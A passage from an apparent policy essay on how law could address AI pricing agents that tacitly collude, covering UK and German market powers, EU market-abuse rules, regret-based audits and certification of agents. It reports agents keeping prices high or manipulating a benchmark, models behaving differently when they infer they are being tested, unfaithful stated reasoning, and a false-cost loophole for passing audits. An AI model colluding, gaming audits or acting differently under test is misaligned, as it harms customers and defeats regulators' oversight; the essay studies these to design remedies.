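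A court order to make the agents short-sighted works less well for language models, which Fish and colleagues found can't be relied on to become short-sighted when told to. The court would have to make the shops replace their agents with something simpler, and the shops would lose whatever else the agents did well.

Hiding rivals' prices from the agents is a cruder remedy. An agent that can't see a rival's price cut can still detect a drop in its own sales. Hiding prices also wouldn't correct programs that have learned to be too cautious, as some of Dou and colleagues' did, and it would stop a shop from responding when a cheaper competitor opened nearby.

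Software therefore weakens the objection that no court order could work, but it doesn't help a court decide whether $15 is too high.

### Market investigations and British cement

The UK has had an effects-based rule since the Enterprise Act 2002. Investigators must decide whether any feature of a market "prevents, restricts or distorts competition", according to the Competition Commission's *Summary of provisional findings report* (2013). If one does, there is an "adverse effect on competition", and the authority can order remedies even though no firm has broken the law. When choosing remedies, it may consider customer benefits, such as lower costs, that a remedy would eliminate.

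The best-known use of this power against coordination was in the cement industry. The Office of Fair Trading referred cement, ready-mix concrete and aggregates such as sand and gravel to the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, in January 2012. The CMA's *Aggregates, cement and ready-mix concrete market investigation* lists its concerns, including barriers to entry, nearly identical products, transparent markets and the same firms competing in several markets.

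In its working paper *Coordinated effects in Great Britain cement*, the Competition Commission looked for coordination by checking whether market conditions allowed it, whether the firms' conduct and results were consistent with it, and what mechanism could sustain it. This is more reliable than looking only at prices, because a high price has many possible causes. But AI agents may coordinate without any of the usual mechanisms, as did the pair in Tran and Yu's experiment that never punished a price cut.

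The investigators found that the cement market's structure and the conduct of firms in it helped the three largest producers, Lafarge Tarmac, Cemex and Hanson, to coordinate, according to Global Cement's *UK Competition Commission to create new cement producer*. KHL's *UK cement market to be broken up* (2014) reports an estimated cost to cement customers of at least £30 million a year. Weak competition in ground slag, a partial substitute for cement, cost another £15 to £20 million. The investigators found no problem in aggregates or ready-mix concrete, according to CemNet's *UK regulator demands domestic shake up* (2014).

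The Commission required Lafarge Tarmac to sell a cement plant so that a new producer could enter the market, and Hanson to sell a slag plant. In 2016 the CMA restricted the publication of production and sales data and banned suppliers from sending customers generic letters announcing price increases, from which rivals could also learn what was coming.

It is hard to say how much customers gained. Lafarge was merging with Holcim, another large cement company. The European Commission approved the merger on condition that they sell the Lafarge Tarmac business in the UK, and the CMA later let the Cauldon cement plant in Staffordshire pass to the merged group. The CMA's case record shows these changes in ownership but gives no later cement prices. Even if prices fell, it would be hard to separate the effect of the remedies from that of the merger.

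Of these remedies, helping a fifth shop to open might work for the four shops, since a fifth seller brought prices down in Keppo and colleagues' simulations. Restricting information would be harder. A cement supplier can quote each customer a price privately, but a shop can't easily hide its prices from rivals without also hiding them from customers.

The cement case also took more than four years from the referral to the last main order. If a case against the four shops took as long, their customers would overpay by about $10 million in that time and get no refund.

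### Germany's Section 32f

Germany adopted a similar power in November 2023, in Section 32f of its Competition Act. *Germany's New Competition Tool* (Franck and Peitz, 2024) explains that the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, first studies a whole industry. If it finds a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition", it can order remedies. High prices and poor choice are typical signs, and the statute lists "uniform or coordinated behaviour" among the possible causes. *The 11th Amendment to the Act and Germany´s new competition tool* (Wagner-von Papp, 2023) points out that the malfunctioning need not result from a breach of competition law.

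As passed in 2023, the law covered only problems that had lasted or recurred over three years, with no sign that they would probably end within two more. The problem also had to affect a market of at least national size or several separate markets, so the law would not have covered four shops in one town. Possible remedies included a ban on disclosing certain information, which can make tacit collusion harder. Dominant firms and the largest digital companies could also be forced to sell part of their business.

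Franck and Peitz calculate that a firm ordered to sell assets would receive at least three quarters of their value, partly from compensation for a low sale price. That is reasonable for a firm that has done nothing wrong, but a firm held liable would normally have to pay rather than be compensated.

Parliament greatly broadened the power in April 2026, in a package of laws against high fuel prices. According to *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026), the authority could previously impose remedies only on firms that had contributed significantly to the problem, and only if ordinary competition law probably wouldn't solve it. It also had to issue a separate finding that competition was malfunctioning, which firms could challenge in court. The amendment removed all these conditions. Rengier and Preetz, who advised a major oil company on the legislation, note that the wording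 now seems to cover firms that merely operate in a troubled market, although the constitutional principles of fault and proportionality should limit this. The German chamber of commerce federation (DIHK) objected in its *Position Statement* that firms would lose the chance to have the finding reviewed before remedies followed.

The objection is fair, but dropping the requirement of a significant contribution makes the law more useful against emergent coordination. When four agents settle on $15 together, it may be impossible to tell which contributed most.

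The first case under Section 32f began in March 2025 and concerns wholesale fuel. Betriebs-Berater (2025) quotes the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, as saying that ordinary competition law depends on a breach by individual firms, so it reaches its limits when the structure of an industry disturbs competition. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the investigation focused on Argus Media and S&P Global, which publish detailed fuel prices that could make collusion easier.

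The authority wanted to know who supplied the two companies with prices. In April 2026 a Düsseldorf court ruled that the companies need not answer until it had decided their appeals. The court doubted that the authority could issue binding requests for information in such a case, and gave more weight to protecting journalists' sources. The authority appealed and suspended the case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the dispute on 23 February 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH prüft Auskunftspflicht im Kraftstoffgroßhandel*). By then, more than three years after the law took effect, the authority will still not have imposed a remedy in its first case.

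The Düsseldorf court also doubted that the price services should have to remedy a distortion in the fuel market, because they don't trade in fuel. By the same reasoning, the authority could give orders to the four shops but not to a vendor that supplied all four with the same pricing agent, even though the vendor could change the agent's behaviour with one update.

The idea is spreading anyway. Franck and Peitz list similar powers in Iceland, Greece, Italy and Denmark. Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry into airlines' pricing algorithms in November 2023 and highlighted its power to impose remedies.

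### Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation

In financial markets, the EU goes further by punishing some effects directly. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines market manipulation partly by its effect on the market. This part of the definition does not mention intent. It covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an "abnormal or artificial level".

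A trader can avoid liability by showing that they had legitimate reasons for the trade and that it conformed to a market practice the national regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted very few practices, so on paper the defence is narrow. In *IMC Securities* (2011), a case under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a price can be artificial even if it lasts only briefly.

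National regulators must be able to fine companies at least €15 million or 15 percent of annual turnover for serious breaches. Intent matters more in criminal law, since a companion directive requires member states to criminalize manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

Article 12 would probably cover the agent that bought shares at a loss to raise the benchmark used in its firm's contract. A regulator could argue that the higher benchmark was artificial without considering what anyone at the firm intended. The Article also covers "any other behaviour" that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark.

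Article 12 applies much less clearly to agents that coordinate. Four trading agents that keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices give no false signal, because they honour every quote. A regulator could call the gap abnormal, but any one of the four firms could reply that its own quotes didn't secure the gap. The Article mentions persons "acting in collaboration" to dominate a market, but agents that never communicate are hard to describe that way. Dou and colleagues' cautious programs are even harder to bring under the Article, because their fault was trading too little.

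The word "artificial" also serves much of the same function as intent does in US law. Every large purchase moves the price, so a regulator has to explain why a particular movement was abnormal. If the regulator argues that no honest trader would have bought at a loss, the test for the effect depends partly on the trader's purpose.

### Orders about the future and payment for the past

The British and German powers work without proof of wrongdoing partly because they require relatively little of the firms. Franck and Peitz describe Section 32f as "directed solely at the future", with no attempt to label past conduct unlawful. To ban generic price letters, an authority needs good evidence that competition is weak and that the ban would help, but it doesn't need to work out what each customer should have paid in the past.

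Damages require that number. Fines don't always require it, but they raise a problem of fairness, because a firm should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. Even Germany's reformed power to take away a firm's gains applies only to conduct that violates competition law. SZA reports that the Bundeskartellamt recently used this power for the first time, ordering Amazon to give up €59 million for limiting the visibility of merchants' offers that Amazon considered too expensive.

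But a rule that only restricts future conduct hardly deters anyone. The four shops earn an extra $1.8 million a year, and the worst they can expect from a market investigation is an order, several years later, to stop. A careful owner has no financial reason to check what the agent is doing before the regulator investigates.

A legislature could make firms pay only for harm that continues after a regulator has formally found coordination. The shop owners would then know that the $15 price was a problem and roughly why. Customers would get no compensation for earlier harm, but the shops would have a reason to fix their agents quickly instead of spending years on appeals. This rule would be easier to defend than backdated fines for owners who had no warning.

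Germany has already gone beyond this for fuel. Section 29a, also in force since April 2026, prohibits refineries and wholesalers with market power from charging prices that "unreasonably" exceed their costs, and the Bundeskartellamt can fine violators. Rengier and Preetz explain that a suspected firm must disclose its costs and, if these are well above what is customary in the market, show that they are reasonable. This comes close to punishing a firm for its price alone. But the rule applies only to firms with market power in one industry, and someone must still decide what price would be reasonable.

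### Estimating the competitive price

Economists usually estimate a competitive price from prices before the suspected coordination began, prices in a similar market, costs plus a normal margin, or a model of how customers and sellers behave.

The four shops charged $12 before they adopted agents, so that price would be a good guide if nothing else had changed. It becomes less useful once agents have been setting prices for years. Similar markets may also be a poor guide, because shops in the next town may use the same agents and charge $15 too. Losing the comparison with similar markets could be serious. Rengier and Preetz note that German authorities and courts have relied almost entirely on it to judge whether prices were excessive, and have rarely compared prices with costs because doing so is difficult.

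Costs are less objective than they sound, because firms often sell many products from the same buildings with the same staff, and someone has to decide how to divide the shared costs. When the Bundeskartellamt began examining refinery prices, the head of the German fuel industry's association called collecting the data a huge problem and said companies mostly didn't have it, according to Autohaus' *Daten der Raffinerien*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a shop that sells thousands of products could truthfully make the same complaint.

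That leaves a model. When similar shops compete, each one's best price depends on how many sales it would lose by charging more than the others:

competitive price − cost = units one shop sells / units it would lose by raising its price $1 alone

At $12, each shop sells 25,000 units a month. If a shop would lose 12,500 of those sales by charging $1 more than its rivals, the formula gives a margin of $2, which matches the competitive price of $12. If customers were more attached to their usual shop, it would lose fewer sales from the same increase, and the competitive price would be higher.

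| Units a shop would lose by raising its price $1 alone | Competitive price | Yearly overcharge at $15 | Shops' extra yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | $12 | $2.52 million | $1.80 million |
| 7,500 | $13 | $1.68 million | $0.96 million |
| 5,000 | $14 | $0.84 million | $0.36 million |

Experts who disagree only about how readily customers switch shops could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of three for the overcharge and a factor of five for the profit a court should take away.

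The agents' coordination also makes the disagreement harder to settle. As long as all four shops change their prices together, their sales records show only what happens when everyone charges a dollar more. Each shop then loses 2,500 units a month, whichever row of the table is correct. To estimate switching, an expert needs periods in which one shop charged more or less than the others.

The agents' logs might contain a few such periods from when they were still adjusting. If not, a court could order a test in which one shop changes some of its prices for a few weeks. This would take only a minor change to a pricing agent's settings, though it would be a strange request to make of a human shopkeeper. The other shops' agents would have to hold their prices still during the test, or it would measure their reactions too.

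Courts already estimate such figures in cartel cases, and it often goes badly. SZA describes a new step-by-step method that a Stuttgart court developed for a bathroom-fittings cartel and that is now under appeal. In July 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent back a claim for at least €270 million over timber sales in Baden-Württemberg, partly because the findings didn't show whether there could have been more competition without the alleged agreements.

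An outcome-based rule depends more on the estimate of the competitive price than cartel law does. In a cartel case, a court first decides that the firms did something wrong, and an error in the estimate then changes how much they owe. Under a pure outcome-based rule, the estimate determines whether they did anything wrong, so the shops are innocent if the true competitive price is $15.

### Innocent reasons for a high price

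The competitive price could be $15 for ordinary reasons, most obviously higher wholesale costs. Competing shops would also charge $15 if a shortage left them with only 70,000 units a month between them, because customers want exactly 70,000 at that price. $15 would also be the competitive price if each shop had customers loyal enough that it would lose only 3,500 units by charging a dollar more than its rivals. Such loyalty gives a shop market power, but a shop can lawfully earn it by giving good service.

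Shops could prove a rise in costs with invoices and a shortage with stock records. Customer loyalty is much harder to verify, because it depends on how readily customers switch, which the agents' parallel pricing conceals. A sensible rule would accept all three explanations as excuses and require the shops to prove costs and shortages, since they have the records. Requiring them to prove loyalty would be harsher, because they may know no more about it than the customers' experts do.

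Mistakes would be common even with a fairly good test. Suppose regulators screened 1,000 markets where AI agents set prices, and the agents were coordinating in 100 of them. A test that caught 80 percent of these and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest would flag 80 markets with coordination and 90 without it. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever coordination is uncommon. This is a good reason to use price screening to decide where to investigate, and to require more evidence before holding anyone liable.

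Wrongful accusations can also hurt customers. *An Economic Approach to Price Fixing* (Kaplow, 2011) treats discouraging useful conduct as a central drawback of enforcement. In the shortage, a shop that feared liability might keep its price at $12. Customers would then want 100,000 units when only 70,000 existed, and whoever arrived first would get them. A firm might also stay out of a market with few sellers because high prices there would look suspicious, leaving customers with less competition.

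Orders about pricing can also have unintended effects. Since April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* examined data from about 15,000 stations over a 28-day window around the change and estimated that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The increase faded over time, and fuel markets were turbulent that spring, so the rule may not have caused all of it. Still, the result gives regulators reason to doubt that a simple restriction on pricing will help customers.

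These drawbacks don't rule out outcome-based rules, because doing nothing also harms the customers of coordinating agents every month. But they favour remedies that do little damage if the regulator is wrong. If the other four shops were innocent, helping a new shop to open would still be useful, but a $2.52 million bill would not.

### Benchmarks for harm without a price

The benchmark may be easier to find when agents overload a shared system, because the same jobs can be replayed, unlike a month of shopping. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the benchmark is the number of jobs the system would have accepted if each agent had asked once and waited its turn. An engineer could find that number by running the same jobs through an orderly queue.

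Assigning liability for the result is harder. The loss consists of delays, which might cost one firm nothing and make another miss a deadline worth millions. And if any one agent had behaved perfectly, the queue would have been almost as long. An outcome-based rule could still let the operator charge each firm for requests above a published limit, because the operator could count requests without estimating anyone's loss.

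The Flash Crash of 2010 provides a precedent for dealing with sudden market falls based on the outcome. Some shares briefly traded at absurd prices, and US exchanges afterwards cancelled trades made more than 60 percent away from the prices just before the fall. The exchanges could do this without finding out whose algorithm was responsible or what anyone had intended, because the earlier prices were public.

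The cutoff was crude. An investor who had sold at 50 percent below the earlier price got nothing back, and the exchanges chose the figure only after the event. They have since set thresholds in advance, so traders know which trades might be canceled.

Using the price before the fall as a benchmark works when the fall reverses within minutes. If agents all sell a company's shares and the price stays down for a month, they may have overreacted together, or they may have understood bad news before anyone else did. The earlier price is then no longer a reliable benchmark, and a court would have to decide what the company was really worth.

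## Rules on how an agent may behave: forbidden strategies and audits

Before a court can hold the four shops liable for charging $15, it has to work out what they would have charged under competition. A law that forbids certain ways of setting prices might avoid that problem, because experts would examine the agent rather than the market.

Banning a pricing strategy was never practical with human managers. Harrington argues that courts punish communication between rivals, rather than the collusion it leads to, because a manager's strategy exists only in her head. A judge can see her prices but has to guess whether she meant them as a threat. Investigators can, at least in principle, observe a program's strategy directly.

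### Forbidden strategies

Harrington would ban pricing algorithms with certain properties. A shop that used one would be liable even if it had never communicated with a rival and didn't know what its software was doing. Investigators could prove the violation by reading the code, or by feeding the program invented market data and checking what prices it set.

Reading the code can work for Q-learning, because the program's strategy is a table that an expert can read. It reveals very little about a deep neural network, so investigators would have to rely mostly on test inputs. To look for retaliation, they would hold the shop's costs and demand constant and change only its rivals' prices. Suppose they tell one of the four agents that the other three shops charge $15, and then that one of those shops has dropped to $14. With the demand in this example, a shop maximizing only this month's profit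 would respond by cutting its price by about 13 cents. An agent that cuts its price by a full dollar is probably punishing the rival's price cut, or following a rule to match the cheapest rival.

In a toy market with only two possible prices, Harrington would forbid any algorithm whose price depends on the rival's past prices. He doesn't suggest this rule for real markets, where a shop may need those prices to predict its own sales. He has no list of properties to forbid there, and proposes a research programme to find some. Researchers would first run many learning algorithms in simulated markets and record which runs ended in high prices. They would then look for properties that the algorithms in those runs shared and those in competitive runs lacked. Finally, they would forbid those properties and run the simulations again, to check that high prices became rarer and that competitive prices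 stayed where they were.

He is fairly hopeful that such properties exist. Automated pricing helps a firm estimate demand, find its best price, react quickly to changes and charge different customers different prices, and none of this requires influencing a rival. Some of these uses even hinder collusion, because an agent that tries out random prices is harder to coordinate with, and rivals can't easily monitor prices that vary from customer to customer.

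Quick reactions seem to be the hardest case for this argument, because they are both competitive and collusive. *Economic Terminators* (Appel, 2024) describes a lawsuit over petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard. A station that cut its price there could expect the others to notice and match it quickly, so it had little reason to cut. An agent that matches a rival's price cut within minutes saves its own customers money that day, but it also teaches the rival that price cuts are unprofitable.

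An agent may also reproduce a forbidden property by using other data. Harrington compares his proposal to efforts to stop machine learning from discriminating by race. Removing race from the data isn't enough if the program can infer it from addresses and incomes. Likewise, an agent forbidden to react to rivals' prices could react to a sudden fall in its own sales.

He suggests Section 5 of the FTC Act as the legal authority, but a new statute would be safer. The judge in the Amazon case held that Section 5 requires anticompetitive intent. If that is right, the FTC would lose against the owners this proposal is meant for, who bought a learning agent without knowing what it would learn.

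### False alarms

To compare possible bans, Harrington uses the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = Pr(flagged | collusive) / Pr(flagged | competitive)

The ratio is the chance that the test flags a collusive agent divided by the chance that it flags a competitive one. If a test flags 80 percent of collusive agents and 10 percent of competitive ones, the ratio is 8.

As with price screening, though, the share of flagged agents that are guilty also depends on how common collusion is:

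odds that a flagged agent is collusive = likelihood ratio × odds before the test

Suppose agents collude in 5 percent of markets. The odds that an agent is colluding are then 1 to 19 before the test and 8 to 19 after the test flags it, so roughly seven in ten flagged shops would be innocent. The likelihood ratio, here 8, would have to exceed 19 to make a flagged agent more likely guilty than not, and reach 171 to make the probability of guilt 90 percent. To reach 171, a test that caught 80 percent of collusive agents could wrongly flag only about one competitive agent in 200.

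As Harrington points out, choosing the ban with the highest ratio doesn't work either, because a very narrow ban might hardly ever catch an innocent shop but still miss most collusion.

A more promising approach is to test only agents in markets where prices already look suspicious. If a price screen also had a ratio of 8, and the two tests' errors were independent, 77 percent of the agents that failed both would be collusive. That is still too low for an automatic penalty, but high enough to justify examining those shops more closely.

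### What a ban on threats misses

Harrington defines collusion as a reward-punishment scheme, so his ban targets threats, but prices can stay high without them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved this for a seller that exploits a rival's learning rule, and one of Tran and Yu's pairs of agents kept cartel-like prices while ignoring price cuts. A tester who lowered a rival's price and waited for retaliation would pass the agents in both cases.

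In each of these cases, at least one seller could have earned more at the time by changing its price while the other kept its price the same. Dou and colleagues likewise found that an overcautious trading program made more money when they forced it to trade more aggressively. In an ordinary competitive market, sellers take such opportunities. A regulator could therefore look for sellers that persistently pass up profits, without having to determine why they do so.

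### Auditing for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned with different prices. The table shows one shop's month when the other three charge $15, and its last column is relevant to a loophole in the audit.

| Price the shop could charge | Units it would sell | Profit at its true cost of $10 | Profit if its cost were $13 |
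|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 55,000 | $110,000 | −$55,000 |
| $13 | 42,500 | $127,500 | $0 |
| $14 | 30,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| $15 (what it charged) | 17,500 | $87,500 | $35,000 |
| $16 | 5,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |

The shop would have earned $32,500 more at $14 than at $15, so that is its regret for not charging $14. At $13 it would have earned slightly more still, which brings its full regret to $40,000. If all four shops charged $12, none could have done better with another price, so each would have zero regret.

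The calculation ignores what the other shops would do next. A shop that stays at $15 because it expects a price cut to start a price war may be making a sensible decision, but it still fails. Turner thought no court could demand that a human seller ignore its rivals' reactions. But computer scientists have developed learning algorithms whose regret shrinks towards zero whatever the rivals do, so a shop that uses software can comply.

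The simplest way to measure regret over many periods is to compare a seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller with inside information can pass this test even when it could have earned more by pricing differently. In their example, two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and buyers value each product at anything up to a dollar. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, because it profits so much from telling the buyers apart. But whenever it charged 66 cents, it would have earned more by charging 60.

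The audit therefore uses calibrated regret, which considers each price separately:

calibrated regret = the most a seller could have gained, on average per period, by replacing each price it charged with another price every time it charged it

This lets sellers use what they know. A hotel and its rival can both charge more on weekdays, because business travellers need rooms then, and still pass. Each hotel's price has to be close to its best price on weekdays and, separately, at weekends.

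*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) strengthens the case for this measure. It constructs a market without inside information in which one seller manipulates another into charging high prices, yet both pass the simpler test. The paper also replies to the theorem about high prices without threats. In the theorem's setting, the seller that learns from experience may have no calibrated regret, but the seller that exploits it does. In the earlier example, seller B earned $2 a day on average by tossing a coin to choose between prices of $10 and $4, when it could have earned $9.98 by always charging a cent less than A. Seller B would fail the calibrated regret test by almost $8 a day, although it never threatened anyone.

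Two sellers can't both be free of calibrated regret, at their true costs, while they hold prices above the competitive level. This gives the audit an advantage over most tests, which an agent can pass by itself and still do harm in a group. In the four-shop market, all four could pass the audit only at a price of $12.

### What the shop has to record

A shop that always charges $15 never finds out what it would have sold at $14, so the original audit requires the shop to randomise its prices. In each period, the shop's software gives every possible price some chance of being chosen, and the shop records those chances, the price drawn and the units sold.

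An auditor can then estimate sales at prices the shop rarely charged. If the software picks $14 one time in twenty, the auditor multiplies the sales in those periods by 20 and counts the other periods as zero. On average, the result equals what the shop would have sold if it had always charged $14. The shop doesn't have to hand over its source code or know anything about its rivals' software.

Randomising prices reduces a shop's profit. Suppose a competitive shop that usually charges $12 picks at random among the five prices in the table in a quarter of all periods, so that it charges each one at least 5 percent of the time. This would cost it about 16 percent of its profit. If it randomly tried each price only 1 percent of the time, the loss would fall to about 3 percent, but the auditor would need roughly 23 times as much data.

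The amount of data required is a serious problem in any case. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that it grows with the square of the number of prices, and that halving the regret the regulator will tolerate quadruples it. The shop's regret of $40,000 is about 4.5 percent of the product of its highest price and its highest possible sales. The 2024 formula requires about 380 million pricing periods to measure regret to within 2 percent of that product with 95 percent confidence, if the shop charges each price 5 percent of the time. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need more than 3,000 years. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and a practical test would probably need far less data, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits busy online markets better than others.

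Their 2025 refinement drops the requirement to try every price. Some sellers never want to charge certain amounts, for example because they prefer $2.99 to $3.00, and many have no record of the probabilities behind their prices. The new audit fills each gap with the worst possibility that fits the data. Suppose the shop has tried $13 and sold 42,500 units but has never tried $14. The auditor knows that the shop wouldn't have sold more at $14 than at $13, so it could have earned at most $170,000 at $14. Its regret could therefore be as high as $82,500, when the true figure for $14 is $32,500. Missing data counts against the shop, but it can still avoid prices it dislikes as long as the auditor can tell from its other records that they wouldn't have been much more profitable.

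### The false-cost loophole

The seller's regret also depends on its costs, which the regulator may not know. The audit therefore considers a range of possible costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. Passing proves only that the seller's prices were close to its best choices for some cost in that range.

Suppose the shop claims that each unit costs it $13 instead of $10. Its profit would then be $35,000 at a price of $15, $30,000 at $14 and nothing at $13. Charging $15 looks like the best it could do, so its regret is zero and it passes the audit. If the auditor also considered prices in cents, the shop would have to claim a cost of about $13.60 to pass.

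Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and show that it exists even when no one lies. They ran Q-learning programs that knew their true costs and settled on high prices. The audit detected high regret when the regulator had a narrow and accurate range of costs, but the same programs appeared to have low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and requiring outside software suppliers to log the costs their customers enter.

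This brings back part of the problem with outcome-based liability, but the regulator needs only a ceiling on the shop's cost, not the exact cost or the competitive price. With a ceiling of $11, the shop's regret would be at least $20,000 and it would fail the audit. Invoices would often be enough to set the ceiling. They would be less reliable for a chain that owned its wholesaler, because the wholesaler could charge the shop $13 and issue genuine invoices for that amount.

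### Innocent failures and guilty passes

A seller can also fail by being bad at pricing. Hartline notes that no one can distinguish a seller that posts a high price as part of a scheme from one that does so out of ignorance. Hartline and colleagues aren't worried by this, because good optimisation algorithms are readily available and a firm has no good business reason to use a worse one. Their view is reasonable when the incompetent price is too high, since customers suffer whether the seller is scheming or ignorant.

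Punishing a seller for regret is less reasonable when its price is too low. If three shops charge $12 and a new one charges $11 to attract customers, the new shop gives up $12,500 a month and so has regret, but punishing it would be absurd. A regulator could probably avoid this by counting only the profit a seller would have gained from lowering its price.

The audit also works poorly for some kinds of harm. It uses regret to detect sellers that compete less than they would in a competitive market, but a queue collapses because no agent holds back. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, an agent that had asked for a slot less often would probably have got fewer jobs, so the agents' regret was probably low, and an agent that waited its turn would have looked worse in the audit.

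### Agents that change

Language models make it harder to say what an investigator should test. Harrington already worried that a learning program might have changed since the period that raised suspicion. A shop's language-model agent can change overnight if the developer updates the model or the owner rewrites the prompt, and the notes the agent keeps also alter its behaviour. To repeat a decision, investigators would need the exact version of the model, the prompt, the notes and the market data the agent saw. A law could require shops to keep all of this, but some developers withdraw old models after a year or two.

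The agent's rivals also matter. Lee tested only 11 of the 35 markets that four sellers can form from four models. With ten models on sale, four sellers could form 715 markets, even if they all used the same prompt. A shop could truthfully report that its agent had behaved well against copies of itself, but that result might be a poor guide to how the agent would behave in the market it was about to enter.

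Hartline and colleagues had objected to test inputs even before considering language models. They argue that testers can try only a small share of the situations a pricing program may meet, and that real situations may look nothing like the tested ones. They also mention Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

An audit of real sales avoids much of this because it judges what happened rather than what the agent is like. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one, and passes if the competitive program happens to run. An auditor therefore doesn't have to work out whether a new prompt or a model update caused a change in prices, though letting this seller pass may seem too generous. However, a pass in March is weak evidence of how the seller will behave in April, and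 customers have already paid by the time a seller fails an audit.

### Telling agents not to collude

Results are mixed on whether owners can get their agents to compete simply by instructing them to. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini agents respond to explicit prompts to avoid collusion. Garra found a partial effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. He tested three remedies using the two-seller market and the more profit-focused prompt from Fish and colleagues. The index below is based on prices rather than profits, with 0 as the competitive price and 1 as the monopoly price.

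| Remedy | Average price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profits | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning cut the excess by more than half, but prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level. Deducting damages worked better. In each period, a program estimated the probability that a regulator would detect the high prices, multiplied it by the firm's accumulated overcharges, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The third seller picked random prices around the old competitive level, and the other two sellers' prices ended up below the new competitive level.

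Seven runs with one model are only suggestive, and real damages would work differently. The deduction in the experiment was immediate, whereas a shop might pay damages years after its agent raised the price. The experimenter also knew the exact competitive price, which courts find hard to estimate.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) got a starker result in a market where two firms each decide how much of two products to make. They did 90 runs for each set of rules, using six combinations of models. Without rules, half of the runs ended in what they classed as severe collusion, with the firms largely dividing the products between them. Adding a written ban on collusion to the prompt lowered that share to 44 percent, but the change was too small and inconsistent to count as a reliable improvement.

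Enforced rules reduced it to 5.6 percent. A separate program monitored how much each firm produced and issued warnings when the firms seemed to be dividing the market. Repeated violations led to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, and eventually to suspension. The agents could see their current status and how to recover from a penalty.

This is encouraging, but the agents still often broke the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. It also looked for some of the same patterns that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion, namely how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. Agents could have learned to avoid those patterns while restricting competition in some other way. Total profits did fall by about 16 percent, though partly because of the fines.

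Together, the experiments suggest that an instruction in the prompt is easy to add but is a poor safeguard. If a law required only that instruction, every shop could comply without reliably lowering prices.

Requiring shops to use different models isn't a dependable remedy either. Lee reports that in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. Lee also found that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. Pairing different kinds of program may help more. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices were 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent if it was still learning, compared with 22 percent for two patient language models. But a regulator could not sensibly require one shop to use older technology than another.

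### Certifying agents before they set prices

A stricter rule would require an agent to be certified before it makes any market decisions. Appel recommends that enforcers develop the ability to assess an algorithm's potential to collude in advance. Hartline and colleagues describe how this might work, though they do not favour it over their own audit. The regulator would publish a standard procedure and prepare a set of test cases. Sellers would upload their algorithms or bring them to the regulator's premises, and the law would prohibit any that failed.

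Certification is practical for small firms. The owner of one shop can't run hundreds of simulated markets, but a vendor that supplies a thousand shops can, and each owner could then look for a certificate to see which products are safe to buy. Certification could also prevent harm, whereas an audit only detects it afterwards.

For language-model agents, however, a certificate would have to cover a specific combination of model version, prompt, data access and schedule for changing prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents behaved differently depending on how often they chose prices and how much they saw of their rivals. If every change required a new certificate, vendors would either update their products slowly or apply constantly. If small changes were exempt, the regulator would have to decide which changes count as small. That would be hard, because Fish and colleagues changed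 prices substantially by rewording a few lines of the prompt.

Agents may also recognise the test. According to research cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, so an agent could earn its certificate and still keep prices high in a real market. Volkswagen's engineers designed their cars to behave differently in tests, but a pricing agent might do so without anyone having planned it, because a simulated market with four sellers and constant costs looks like an economics experiment.

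Reading the agent's explanations won't reliably solve this. Lee cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its action, and therefore doesn't treat the agents' notes as evidence of why they chose their prices. Garra gives a small example. When he deducted expected damages from profits, prices fell almost to the competitive level, but a search of the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Agents' notes could presumably also fail to show why prices rose.

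Testers could make tests harder for an agent to recognize by replaying real sales records instead of invented ones, and by mixing test requests into the agent's normal work. They could also treat a certificate as provisional and withdraw it if the agent's regret in actual trading was high. If the regulator also checked every ordinary day's sales, an agent would gain much less from behaving well only when it suspects a test.

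## Duties to test, limit and supervise agents

Even without a list of forbidden pricing strategies, a law could require each shop owner to test the agent before using it, limit what it may charge and monitor it. A regulator would then judge the owner's precautions and wouldn't have to decide whether $15 was too high. Financial regulators have imposed duties like these on trading firms for more than a decade, largely because of failures that nobody intended.

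### The Market Access Rule

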